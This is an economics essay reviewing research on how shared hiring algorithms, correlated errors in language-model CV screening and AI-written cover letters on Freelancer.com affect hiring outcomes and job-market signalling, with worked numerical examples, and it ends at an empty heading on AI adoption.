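In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They would agree on who is best if they could observe ability directly, but they must rely on imperfect rankings. Each firm chooses between a ranking by its own recruiters and one by an algorithm. The two firms' recruiters make errors independently, whereas the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its chosen ranking.

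Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and only A is any good. Recruiters rank A first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks A first 75% of the time, second 8% and third 17%. In both cases, B and C are equally likely to fill either of the other places.

If both firms use recruiters, the firm that goes first hires A 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm hires A 70% of the time. Its recruiters rank A first 60% of the time and second another 20% of the time, and in half of those second-place cases the first firm has already hired their first choice. The chance that one of the two firms hires A is therefore 60% + 40% × 70% = 88%.

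If both firms use the algorithm, they work down the same list and miss A only when A is last, so one of them hires A 75% + 8% = 83% of the time.

The table also covers the case where only one firm uses the algorithm. That firm hires A 75% of the time when it goes first and 31.6% when it goes second, an average of 53.3%.

| Firms using the algorithm | A user's chance of hiring A | A non-user's chance of hiring A | Chance that either firm hires A |
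|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| One | 53.3% | 38.8% | 92.1% |
| Both | 41.5% | – | 83.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. If its rival uses recruiters, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring A from 44.0% to 53.3%. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 38.8% to 41.5%. So both firms switch, and each firm's chance falls from 44.0% to 41.5%. A firm that tested the algorithm before its rival had it would correctly find a gain of about 9 percentage points. Once both firms use it, each gains 2.75 points from its own switch (the direct effect) and loses 5.25 points from its rival's (the spillover), for a total loss of 2.5 points.

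The loss arises because the second firm corrects fewer of the first firm's errors when both use the algorithm. With the algorithm, the first firm misses A 25% of the time instead of 40%. But after a miss, independent recruiters at the second firm find A 70% of the time, while the shared algorithm finds A only 32% of the time (8 cases in 25). The best outcome in the table is for one firm to use the algorithm and the other to keep its recruiters, but neither firm wants to be the one that keeps its recruiters.

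### How general the result is

The harm occurs only when the algorithm is somewhat better than recruiters. Suppose that when the algorithm doesn't rank A first, it is equally likely to rank A second or third. If it ranks A first less than 67% of the time, a firm whose rival already uses it does better with its own recruiters, so the two firms don't both adopt it. If it ranks A first more than 76% of the time, sharing it is better than using two independent sets of recruiters. Between 67% and 76%, both firms adopt it and hire A less often than before.

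Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that harmful accuracy levels exist for any number of candidates if two conditions hold. One is that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm choosing second does better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the recruiters. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses this algorithm prefers its own recruiters, because they offer an independent opinion. As the algorithm improves, the firm eventually does equally well with either, given that its rival uses the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm using recruiters does better if its rival also uses recruiters, so both firms would gain if both gave up the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly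 more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers to adopt it, but both would still do better if neither did.

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, total quality is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm does no harm, because the next name on a list that another firm has already hired from is as good a choice as the top name on a new list. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that harm is possible in ordinary conditions, but estimating its size requires data.

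### When every employer rejects the same person

The other harm falls on applicants. In the example, the chance that both firms pass over A rises from 12% to 17%. If an algorithm consistently misreads someone's CV, applying to other employers that use it does not help.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that this makes monoculture worse overall. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) They point out that with a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. In the example, three candidates compete for two jobs, so one always misses out. Under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm is first in line at the next. If firms rank independently and each has a different first choice, someone whom every firm ranks second can end up without a job.

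This argument works if firms fill a set number of posts from a ranking. Screening software often passes or fails each application instead, and a person may never look at those that fail. If five employers each independently fail half of all applicants, about 3% of people who apply to all five fail everywhere, compared with 50% if the employers share one algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is worth little to someone who doesn't get the job, and that using separate algorithms doesn't increase the number of jobs.

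That is a good answer to the claim that monoculture raises unemployment, but the same people might still miss out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan argue that any decent algorithm would respond to new credentials and recent work, and that several independent algorithms could also keep excluding the same person. How quickly an algorithm responds depends on its design, and at least one deployed system was slow to respond.

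### Rejections in a deployed system

That system belonged to pymetrics, whose clients had applicants play online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. The company stored the results and reused them for any further application within 330 days, so one poor performance could count against an applicant for most of a year. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records of 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The 1,746 positions in the data shared 555 models, and 42 of those models served more than one employer.

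On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each application had independently had a 41.8% chance of failing, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejection than would be expected by chance at every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, got no recommendation.

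The researchers also ran 939 past applicants through 495 of the models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. But an applicant would have had to apply to 25 positions to reduce the risk of being rejected for all of them to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

The data include no separate measure of ability, so some of these people may have been unsuited to the jobs. Employers making independent decisions would also reject many of the same people. To see how often this happens, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Repeated rejections in the experiment were about as common as chance predicts. However, the researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed the main reason independent employers would agree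 about real applicants.

Hedden and Raghavan cite evidence that human recruiters share biases too, for example in favour of attractive candidates and against those with foreign accents. This weakens the case against the algorithm. Suppose the two firms' recruiters in the worked example produce identical rankings some of the time and independent ones otherwise. When the rankings are identical, one firm or the other hires A 80% of the time. The recruiters lose their advantage over the shared algorithm if their rankings are identical more than 62.5% of the time.

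### How far language models' errors coincide

Employers can screen CVs with language models from different companies, but their decisions may be less independent than this suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

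Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate CVs for real job descriptions and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms used models chosen at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview. That share would have been 0.3% if each firm had picked applicants independently at random, and 75% if all the firms had used the same model.

The results were more mixed when the researchers simulated a whole job market with a fixed number of posts. Firms did worse with a single shared model than with a variety of models. But they did best when each used one of the latest models, because the greater accuracy of these models outweighed the fact that their errors were more similar than those of randomly chosen ones. Applicants who found jobs were more likely to get one they wanted under a shared model, because those who got any offers got many and could choose between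 them.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten more recent models by having each repeatedly choose which of two candidates to call for interview. It counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The share of candidates excluded this way was 5.6% before post-training (the later stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant) and 17.3% after it. The share would have been about 1% if every model had chosen at random.

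Most of this increase seems to come from agreement about qualifications. Post-trained models paid more attention to skills and experience, so they more often agreed on the stronger candidate. Employers want this, and the rejected candidate may have been a worse match. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The exclusion rate was 20.1% for the older group and 14.5% for the younger one. An audit of one model could reveal its bias against older people, but not that the same individuals are rejected almost everywhere.

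*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a serious problem with measurements of this kind, which is that two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for difficulty in multiple-choice data like those Kim and colleagues had used, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

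This does not rule out a monoculture, because the researchers had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the method classes the question as hard and attributes their shared errors to its difficulty. OpenAI's models appeared almost uncorrelated when analysed alone, but the correlation reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies. The same answers are therefore consistent with a strong monoculture or with hardly any, depending on which models the analysis includes.

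The most useful comparison is between the models and the recruiters they replace. A shared model adds little harm if an unusual CV would mislead most recruiters too, but the applicant loses a real chance if different recruiters would have read it differently. Neither CV study compared the models with a panel of independent recruiters.

### Limits on the loss when firms choose freely

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2025) generalizes the 2021 model, which Jon Kleinberg co-developed, and puts a limit on the loss. The general version allows any number of firms, each with its own choice of shared and private rankings. The best achievable total quality of hires is at most twice the total in the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a situation in which no firm can do better by changing only its own choice.

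In equilibrium, firms earlier in the queue may already have taken candidates who make up at least half the value of the people firms would hire under the best arrangement. If so, the equilibrium total is at least half the best total. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and firms could get at least that much, on average, by switching to the rankings they would use in the best arrangement. Since none of them wants to switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

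The result requires rankings to be "stochastically consistent". For any two candidates and any two places in the ranking, the better candidate must be at least as likely to have the higher place, whatever the order of the others. The algorithm in the worked example fails this test because, when it doesn't rank A first, it ranks A last about twice as often as second. An algorithm could behave like this if it usually ranked good candidates correctly but made large errors on a few unusual CVs. Kleinberg and colleagues give a looser bound for such cases. In this example, it allows the best total to be up to 5.5 times the equilibrium total, but the actual ratio is only 1.11 (92.1% to 83%). If the violations are severe enough, the ratio has no fixed limit, and the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

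The paradox can occur even when the condition is met. An algorithm that ranks A first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15% is stochastically consistent. Both firms still adopt it, and one or the other hires A 85% of the time instead of 88%.

Kleinberg and colleagues regard their bound as reassuring, but it still allows firms to lose half the possible value. It also covers only the quality of hires, not what happens to any particular applicant, and it assumes that no hire has negative value. Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed for workers who cost more than they produce, and constructed cases where the best outcome is a gain but the equilibrium is a loss, so no ratio can limit the harm. The model also leaves out the price of each ranking. If the algorithm is much cheaper than recruiters, firms may adopt it even when it gives each of them worse hires.

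Free choice also helps only if firms know enough to choose well. In *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025) studied firms that see the same scores and must decide whom to interview. Suppose two firms can each interview one person, and the two best candidates have 90% and 80% chances of passing. If both firms interview the top candidate and would reach the same verdict, they make 0.9 hires between them on average, compared with 1.7 if they interview different candidates. The number of posts filled is therefore not always fixed, an exception that Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge.

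A firm that knows its rival will interview the top candidate has good reason to interview the other candidate instead, because doing so raises its chance of a hire from 45% to 80%. Baek and colleagues show that when many firms with few interview slots reason this way, they do almost as well as if a central planner had assigned the interviews. But a firm would need hundreds of past cases to work out from its own records where competition is weaker. The researchers recommend that hiring platforms tell firms how many others are interviewing each candidate.

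### Pooling many judgements in one algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared algorithm need not rely on a single judgement. It could average the scores that separate algorithms would have given each candidate. They simulated this with 1,000 candidates and varying numbers of firms. The pooled algorithm chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. With pooling, every hiring decision draws on all that the firms collectively know, rather than only the part that one firm's algorithm uses.

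So hires get worse when independent information is lost, and employers can share an algorithm without losing it. But somebody still has to produce the independent judgements. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's a candidate's social media posts, and a vendor may not find it worthwhile to collect both. Hedden and Raghavan admit that pooling information may not be practical. They expect competition to help, because a firm gains an advantage by finding good people everyone else overlooked. This again assumes that firms can afford to look for these people and can tell when they have found them, although a firm rarely learns how well the people it rejected would have done.

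The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is about learning. If the first few recruiters who see a candidate's profile scroll past it, a platform may stop showing it to others and never discover its mistake. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a simple version in which 1,000 people in turn chose between two options of unknown quality, each picking whichever had done better so far. When everyone shared the same information, the group failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups learned independently. A shared algorithm could avoid this by recommending some candidates whose quality is uncertain, but the firm that interviews them takes the risk while every other firm benefits from the result.

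## Cover letters: an AI writing tool on Freelancer.com

Applicants, like employers, use software. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) ran a per-user trial of writing help with nearly half a million people who had just joined an online labour market. Half got a program that underlined mistakes and clumsy phrases in their profile, which serves as a CV on the site, and suggested corrections. The program did not use generative AI, so people still had to write the profile themselves. Employers hired those with the program 8% more often in their first month than those without it.

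According to the January 2023 version of the paper, the trial took place in June and July 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The share of people who found work rose from 3.09% to 3.34%, or about one extra person in every 400. People with the program did not send more applications or ask for higher pay, so the gain came from how employers responded to better writing.

After each job, employers privately rated the worker out of ten, which gave a way to check whether good writing had misled them. The average was 8.84 in both groups. This can rule out only a large disappointment, because only about 7% of the hires in the group with the program would not have happened without it. If employers had rated those workers a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.07, which is within the margin of error.

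Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how many of the extra hires took jobs from other people on the site, since everyone there competes for the same work. They expected this effect to be small, and perhaps welcome if newcomers were taking work from established freelancers. They also predicted that more capable tools would probably "ruin" writing as a signal, meaning something people can observe and use to infer a quality they cannot see. Less than two years after the trial, another labour platform released a more capable tool.

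### The AI Bid Writer

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs such as building a website, and workers apply with a price and a cover letter. On 19 April 2023, the company launched the AI Bid Writer without advance notice. With one click, the tool drafted a letter to fit the job post, using information about the worker. Only workers on the Plus membership plan ($8.95 a month) or higher could use it, and employers could not see who had access or which letters came from the tool.

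*Signaling in the Age of AI*, by Cui, Dias and Ye, analysed 5.8 million applications to 114,244 jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. The average job drew about 51 applications. Nearly two-thirds of eligible workers tried the tool, and after its launch workers used it on 16.8% of all letters, enough to change the letters employers saw.

The researchers scored how tailored each letter was from 0 to 1 by comparing its words with those in the job post, giving more weight to unusual words. For a job adding a horizontally scrolling section to a website, one letter from the tool scored 0.54, while a generic letter about experience and good communication scored 0.001. Before the tool launched, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another had a 17% better chance of winning the job.

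A difference-in-differences comparison then measured the effect of access on individual workers, using 18,248 who were active both before and after the launch and whose access did not change. Workers with and without access were quite different to begin with. In the weeks when they applied for anything, those with access sent about 19 applications and those without sent about 2.

The release of GPT-4 makes it harder to assume that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the Bid Writer. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, about a month before the Bid Writer launched, and the more active workers may have adopted it faster. Cui and colleagues assume that GPT-4's effect on the gap between the groups had levelled off within a month, and they attribute any later widening to the Bid Writer.

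On this basis, access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations. That average includes many letters that workers with access wrote without the tool. Using it raised tailoring by about 1.3 standard deviations. The improvement in tailoring remains even if the groups' trends diverged after the launch by a third more than they ever had before it.

The benefit to workers is much less certain. Access raised the chance of a callback, meaning that the employer opened a private chat, by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.37%. Plausible differences in trend between the groups could account for this 5.2% relative increase. Without the adjustment for GPT-4, the estimate would have been twice as large.

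Cui and colleagues show in an appendix that this estimate equals the effect of access in the post-launch market, plus any difference in how strongly the changed market affected the two groups. To find out how the market itself changed, they had to look at how employers read letters.

### Letters written without the tool also lost value

Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another had a callback rate about 0.49 percentage points higher. After the launch, the difference was about 0.24 points. This 51.8% fall in the correlation between tailoring and callbacks is the study's main result. The correlation between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

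The fall was 69.8% for letters written with the tool and 35.8% for letters written without it. Employers could not see which letters came from the tool, so they seem to have discounted tailored letters in general. The larger fall for assisted letters suggests that they sometimes guessed correctly. A freelancer who kept writing careful letters without the Bid Writer lost about a third of the advantage of doing so because other people used the tool.

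The advantage of a tailored letter shrank at every level of tailoring, so the decline can't be explained entirely by letters becoming more alike and leaving employers less to compare. Employers who had hired on the platform before the launch reduced the weight they gave to tailoring by 51%, compared with 28.5% for those who had not. The experienced employers knew what applications used to look like, so they could more easily notice the change.

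The evidence that the Bid Writer caused this decline is weaker than the evidence that it improved tailoring. The market-level result comes from comparing the same market before and after the launch, with no unaffected market as a control. Some of the letters written "without the tool" were surely written with ChatGPT. The decline appeared in the first month after the launch and lasted, which suggests the Bid Writer was one cause, but the 51.8% probably includes the effect of other AI tools.

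### Why a cover letter carried information

The theory behind these findings goes back to a 1973 paper on job-market signalling by the economist Michael Spence. A signal can be informative even if its content is useless, provided that it is easier for able people to produce. Suppose a tailored letter adds $10 to a worker's expected earnings. An experienced programmer sees quickly what a job involves and can write the letter with $4 worth of effort, while a weaker one would need $15 worth. Only the experienced programmer writes one, so employers can infer ability from the letter. If a tool reduces the effort to $1 worth for both, both send tailored letters and employers can no longer infer ability from them.

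In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk? (Bo Cowgill Pt. 1)*, Benzell and Fradkin use the example of a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The test works because tough people find it easier to pass, even though the dead lion has no value in itself. It stops working when everybody has a gun.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether cover letters on Freelancer.com worked this way. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how closely each letter engaged with the job post, and click records to measure the time each worker took between opening the post and applying. Before ChatGPT, workers took about a minute and a half on average.

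Workers who spent longer on their letters got higher scores and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was about $150. By 2024, the equivalent price cut was $15, and letter scores no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well. Among letters written with the platform's tool, those that took longer had lower scores.

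### A simulated market without the signal

These results do not show who gets hired once letters stop being informative. Nobody observes ability directly, and AI was also changing other things, such as coders' productivity. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT.

In the model, each worker has an ability and a cost of doing the job, and chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. Effort comes more easily to able workers, so their letters are better on average, though luck also plays a part. Employers weigh the price, the letter and the worker's visible record. The researchers used data on which combinations of price and effort won jobs to infer the abilities and costs that would make each worker's choices sensible.

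Employers would pay an estimated $52 more for a worker who is one standard deviation higher in ability. Reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so employers can't easily judge it without informative cover letters. More capable workers also tend to have higher costs, which puts them at a disadvantage when employers choose mainly on price.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with letters that carry no information. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5% and the share of jobs filled by 1.5%. Workers as a group lost 4% of their surplus, even though they no longer spent effort on letters. Employers' surplus barely changed, because lower wages roughly offset the loss from hiring weaker workers.

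All these figures come from a simulation, and nobody has observed such changes in the real market. The simulation removes all the information in letters, whereas real letters kept some of their value. It also relies on estimates of ability based partly on the effort people put into their letters. If some good programmers dislike writing, the model would underestimate their ability, and a market without letters would treat them more fairly than the simulation suggests.

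Cui and colleagues found no change after the launch in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project. This can be reconciled with the simulation. A 1.5% drop in hiring would be hard to detect in a few months of data, and the totals do not change if an employer hires a weaker worker instead of a strong one at a similar price.

The simulated fall in wages should be easier to detect. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average winning bid was 4.6% lower after ChatGPT's release, but the average of all bids fell by nearly as much, so the cause may have nothing to do with signalling. Completion rates hardly changed in either study, which is weak evidence against a large drop in the quality of hires, unless AI also helped weaker coders finish their work.

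### How well the case fits an arms race

In a hypothetical example, two equally good freelancers compete for a job worth $100 to the winner. A writing tool costs $4 in fees and time. If only one freelancer uses it, that person's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. The table shows the expected payoff to one freelancer.

| | Rival does not use the tool | Rival uses the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancer does not use the tool | $50 | $40 |
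| Freelancer uses the tool | $56 | $46 |

Using the tool is worth $6 more whatever the rival does, so both use it. Each then has the same 50% chance of winning as before but is $4 worse off. Neither gains by giving up the tool alone, because their payoff would fall from $46 to $40. This is the payoff structure of an arms race, which requires a prize that does not grow when people compete harder for it and a private gain larger than the tool's cost.

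The fixed prize fits Freelancer.com well. The numbers of jobs posted and filled stayed steady after the launch, so if the Bid Writer helped one worker win a job, another worker almost certainly lost it. The private gain is less certain because the rise in callbacks was fragile. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters.

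Of the table's assumptions, the $4 cost fits this case worst. The Bid Writer was free for workers on eligible plans, and they sent more than three-quarters of its letters within a minute of clicking the button. If the tool in the table saved $4 instead of costing $4, both freelancers would end up with $54, more than before. The loss would then fall on employers, who learn less from the letters, and on workers whose letters used to set them apart. The real applicants also did not start out equal. Those who had written the least tailored letters gained the most tailoring from the tool, so its spread did not simply return everyone to where they started.

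A race in the number of applications fits the data better. In Galdin and Silbert's data, jobs received an average of 28.9 applications before ChatGPT's release and 62.7 after it. Each application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level, almost exactly what one would expect from dividing roughly the same number of hires among more than twice as many applications. Workers spent less time on each application, about 1.1 minutes by 2024, but multiplying that by the number of applications gives roughly 68 minutes of applicants' time per job, up from about 43. Employers seriously considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12.

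It is unclear how much of this growth AI caused. The number of people applying rose from 92,000 to 134,000, while applications per person rose only from 10.4 to 12.8. Cui and colleagues saw no large jump in volume after the Bid Writer's launch, and suggest that the platform's monthly limits, which range from 6 applications on a free plan to 100 on Plus, may have prevented one. Other job sites have no such limits, and Cui and colleagues cite a report from LinkedIn that applications there rose 45% in a year.

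Recruiters are part of this race too. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study, found that recruiters first turned to generative AI because applying for jobs had become so easy. Some grew suspicious of CVs that mirrored the job description too closely and went back to gut instinct. This may lead them to reject people who only appear to have used AI.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, uses a theoretical model to show that an arms race can also occur while letters remain perfectly informative. Suppose being recognised as able is worth $10, and each unit of letter quality costs an able applicant $1 and a weaker one $2. The able applicant must produce 5 units, at a cost of $5, to make copying not worthwhile for the weaker one. If AI cuts the costs to 60 and 80 cents, the able applicant needs 12.5 units and spends $7.50. The able applicant spends more, even though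 each unit is cheaper, because the weaker applicant's costs have fallen by more and it takes much higher quality to stand out.

In Vaccari's model, AI companies can profit by improving their help for weaker applicants, which makes stronger applicants buy more. Letters on Freelancer.com did escalate, with those written using the tool averaging 155 words, against 89 for letters before ChatGPT, and scoring more than twice as high. But employers valued high scores less than before, so most of the extra output did not help able workers stand out.

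### When assistance makes ability easier to see

Wiles and colleagues offer a more hopeful account, in which employers overlook some able applicants because bad writing obscures what they can do. Correcting the writing then reveals their ability. In their model of the trial, able workers differ in how hard they find it to write a good CV, and less able workers cannot produce one however hard they try. Making writing easier therefore lets more of the able workers show employers that they are able.

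This assumption is reasonable for a program that corrects spelling, since it cannot add relevant experience that the writer never mentioned. It is much less reasonable for the Bid Writer, which uses the job post to write a letter that seems tailored to it. The trial also involved only people who joined within a few weeks, so employers had little reason to change how they read profiles. Its result is good evidence about the effect of correcting profiles before the market adapts, but poor evidence about what happens when everyone uses AI to write their letters.

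Even on the hopeful account, the tool can harm workers who don't use it. Suppose that 50 of 100 workers are able, and that only 20 workers, all of them able, write clear CVs. Of the other 80, 30 are able, so an employer who sees an unclear CV puts the chance that the worker is able at 37.5%. If a tool helps 20 more able workers write clearly, only 10 of the remaining 60 are able, and the chance falls to about 17%. An able worker who writes badly and lacks the tool is worse off than before, although employers as a whole are better informed.

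Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, set out a condition that covers both outcomes. In their model, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the applicant's effort, their expertise, the boost they personally get from AI, and random noise. Evaluators see only the total. The accuracy of their judgements depends on the squared correlation between pitch quality and expertise. Without AI, this is V/(V + N), where V is the variance of expertise and N that of the noise. With AI, it becomes

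(V + C)² / [V × (V + B + 2C + N)],

where B is the variance of the boost and C is the covariance between boost and expertise, which is positive if experts gain more from AI than novices do.

One of the paper's illustrations sets V and N to 1 and B to 2. Without AI, the squared correlation is then 0.5. If the boost has nothing to do with expertise, it falls to 0.25, because differences in how much AI helps people act as extra noise. AI makes evaluators more accurate only if C exceeds about 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between expertise and boost. It is not enough, then, for experts to gain slightly more than novices. (In principle, screening could also improve if AI helped novices so much more that a weak pitch became the mark of an expert, but Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely.)

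To test the model, researchers had job candidates and entrepreneurs write pitches with and without ChatGPT. Employers and investors judged the writers' expertise, which the researchers already knew. With ChatGPT available, the evaluators' errors rose by 4% to 9%, and they wanted 6% to 9% more of other, costlier information, such as background checks. On average, AI helped novices slightly more than experts.

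People from non-English-speaking countries showed the opposite result, with experts gaining significantly more than novices and evaluators becoming more accurate. This fits the trial by Wiles and colleagues, in which more than 80% of the workers lived in such countries. But language cannot be the deciding factor, since cover letters also lost much of their value on Freelancer.com, where most workers come from non-English-speaking countries, especially India. The share of the content that the tool supplies probably matters more.

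Cowgill suggests on the podcast that the difficulty of the test matters too. If many applicants are already close to the best possible cover letter, AI can only help the others catch up. A harder task, such as an open-ended data analysis, could let a skilled person do far more with AI than a novice could. There is a hint of this even in the Bid Writer data. Workers who had written well before the launch spent longer editing the tool's drafts, and when the same worker spent about three minutes more on a draft, the chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, against an average of 0.44%. The editing may not have caused this difference, because workers may have taken more care over jobs that suited them.

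Galdin and Silbert add that the effect of AI depends on why applicants use it. Where good jobs are easier to find, applicants can use it to explain what kind of work they want, and clearer letters would improve matching. When 60 people compete for one job, nearly all of them use it to look as strong as possible.

### Reputation in place of letters

When letters became less informative, employers relied more on work histories, which AI cannot easily fake but newcomers do not have. Cui and colleagues found that the link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews on the platform, grew 22% stronger after the launch. They found no clear change at the final hiring stage. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a one-standard-deviation increase in reputation went from being worth a $28 price cut to being worth a $46 one.

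It is uncertain whether newcomers have lost out. Before ChatGPT, people who had never won a job on the platform sent 12.5% of all applications and 8.0% of those that employers seriously considered. Afterwards, they sent 20.7% and 15.0%, so employers did not pass over newcomers' applications more than before. But being considered is only the first step towards being hired, and Freelancer.com is an unusually favourable setting because reviews are so easy to find. Cui and colleagues warn that the loss could be greater for first-time job seekers and college applicants, who have less of a record to rely on.

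Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show in theory why employers may end up ignoring letters altogether. In their model, applicants with equally good records differ in how easily they can polish an application. As those differences grow, a good letter increasingly reflects skill at polishing, and the best hiring rule, which accounts for the effort applicants waste on letters, approaches one based on the record alone. The model assumes that skill at polishing is unrelated to skill at the job, so it does not cover cases where experts get more out of AI.

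Their remedy is to hire people with strong records without asking for a letter, and to give some of the others the option of a more demanding written application. This application has to be demanding enough that weaker applicants would not find it worthwhile even with good tools. Only a few people would be hired this way, and fewer as differences in polishing skill grow, but they would include good workers whom a rule based only on past jobs would miss.

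## Unequal take-up: a tool that narrows gaps in trials and may widen them in use

When employers on Freelancer.com put more weight on past work, established workers tended to benefit, whether or not they used the Bid Writer. A gap between groups can also widen without any such spillover if one group takes up a tool faster than the other, even when the slower group would gain more from it. In that case, a trial that gives both groups the same access will correctly show that the tool narrows the gap, even though the gap widens as the tool spreads outside the trial.

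### An experiment with equal access

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, run between September and November 2025. Most earlier experiments took place within a single company or profession, where hiring has already removed much of the difference in education. In this experiment, 520 participants had finished high school but completed less than half of any further course, and 654 had completed more than half of one.

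Each participant got an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliances shop. They had to read a report containing text, a figure and a table, then write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1 with the report already loaded. Participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards, depending on how well they did.

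The researchers scored the replies from 0 to 10, with two-thirds of the weight on content and one-third on writing. A language model graded each reply ten times, and the researchers averaged the results. Two economics students who marked a tenth of the replies by hand gave similar scores.

The more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group when neither had the assistant and 0.139 higher when both did, so the assistant closed about three-quarters of the gap. It raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations in the less educated group and by 0.834 in the more educated one. Less educated people who had the assistant scored much higher than more educated people who didn't.

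Much of the gap returned when participants no longer had the assistant. Right after the task, everyone answered questions about the same business problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, which suggests they had not simply handed the work to it. But they were 0.200 standard deviations behind more educated participants who had also used it.

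Everyone in the experiment's AI group had the assistant next to the task, a short tutorial and a financial reason to do well. Under these conditions, 81% of the less educated participants and 86% of the more educated ones used it. Cruces and colleagues warn that adoption in real workplaces may be more unequal, which could weaken or reverse the effect they found.

### How the gap depends on who adopts

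Call the group that starts ahead A and the other group B. If p is the share of each group that uses the tool and g is the average gain to its users, then

new gap = old gap + (p_A × g_A) − (p_B × g_B).

Suppose group A scores 60 on average and group B scores 40. The tool adds 15 points for a user in group A and 30 for a user in group B.

| Adoption in group A | Adoption in group B | Average scores | Gap |
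|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60 and 40 | 20 |
| 100% | 100% | 75 and 70 | 5 |
| 60% | 60% | 69 and 58 | 11 |
| 60% | 30% | 69 and 49 | 20 |
| 60% | 15% | 69 and 44.5 | 24.5 |

If everyone uses the tool, the gap falls from 20 points to 5. If 60% of group A and 15% of group B use it, the gap grows to 24.5 points, although each user in group B still gains twice as much as each user in group A. A trial would measure gains of 15 points for group A and 30 for group B in every row of the table.

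The gap widens when the ratio of group B's adoption to group A's is smaller than the ratio of group A's gain to group B's. In the example, group A gains half as much as group B, so the gap widens if group B's adoption is less than half of group A's. In the Argentine experiment, the more educated group gained about two-thirds as much as the less educated one, so the same tool would widen that gap only if the less educated group's adoption were below about two-thirds of the more educated group's.

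The formula assumes that one person's use does not affect another's score. Its gains must also be those of the people who adopt the tool, which may differ from the average gain in a trial. For example, if the first users in group B already score well, they may gain less than 30 points.

In the example, both groups' averages rise and nobody's score falls, since non-users score what they did before. The wider gap still harms non-users if the scores decide who gets a job or a university place, because a non-user with 40 points competes against more people with 75.

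### Who uses AI

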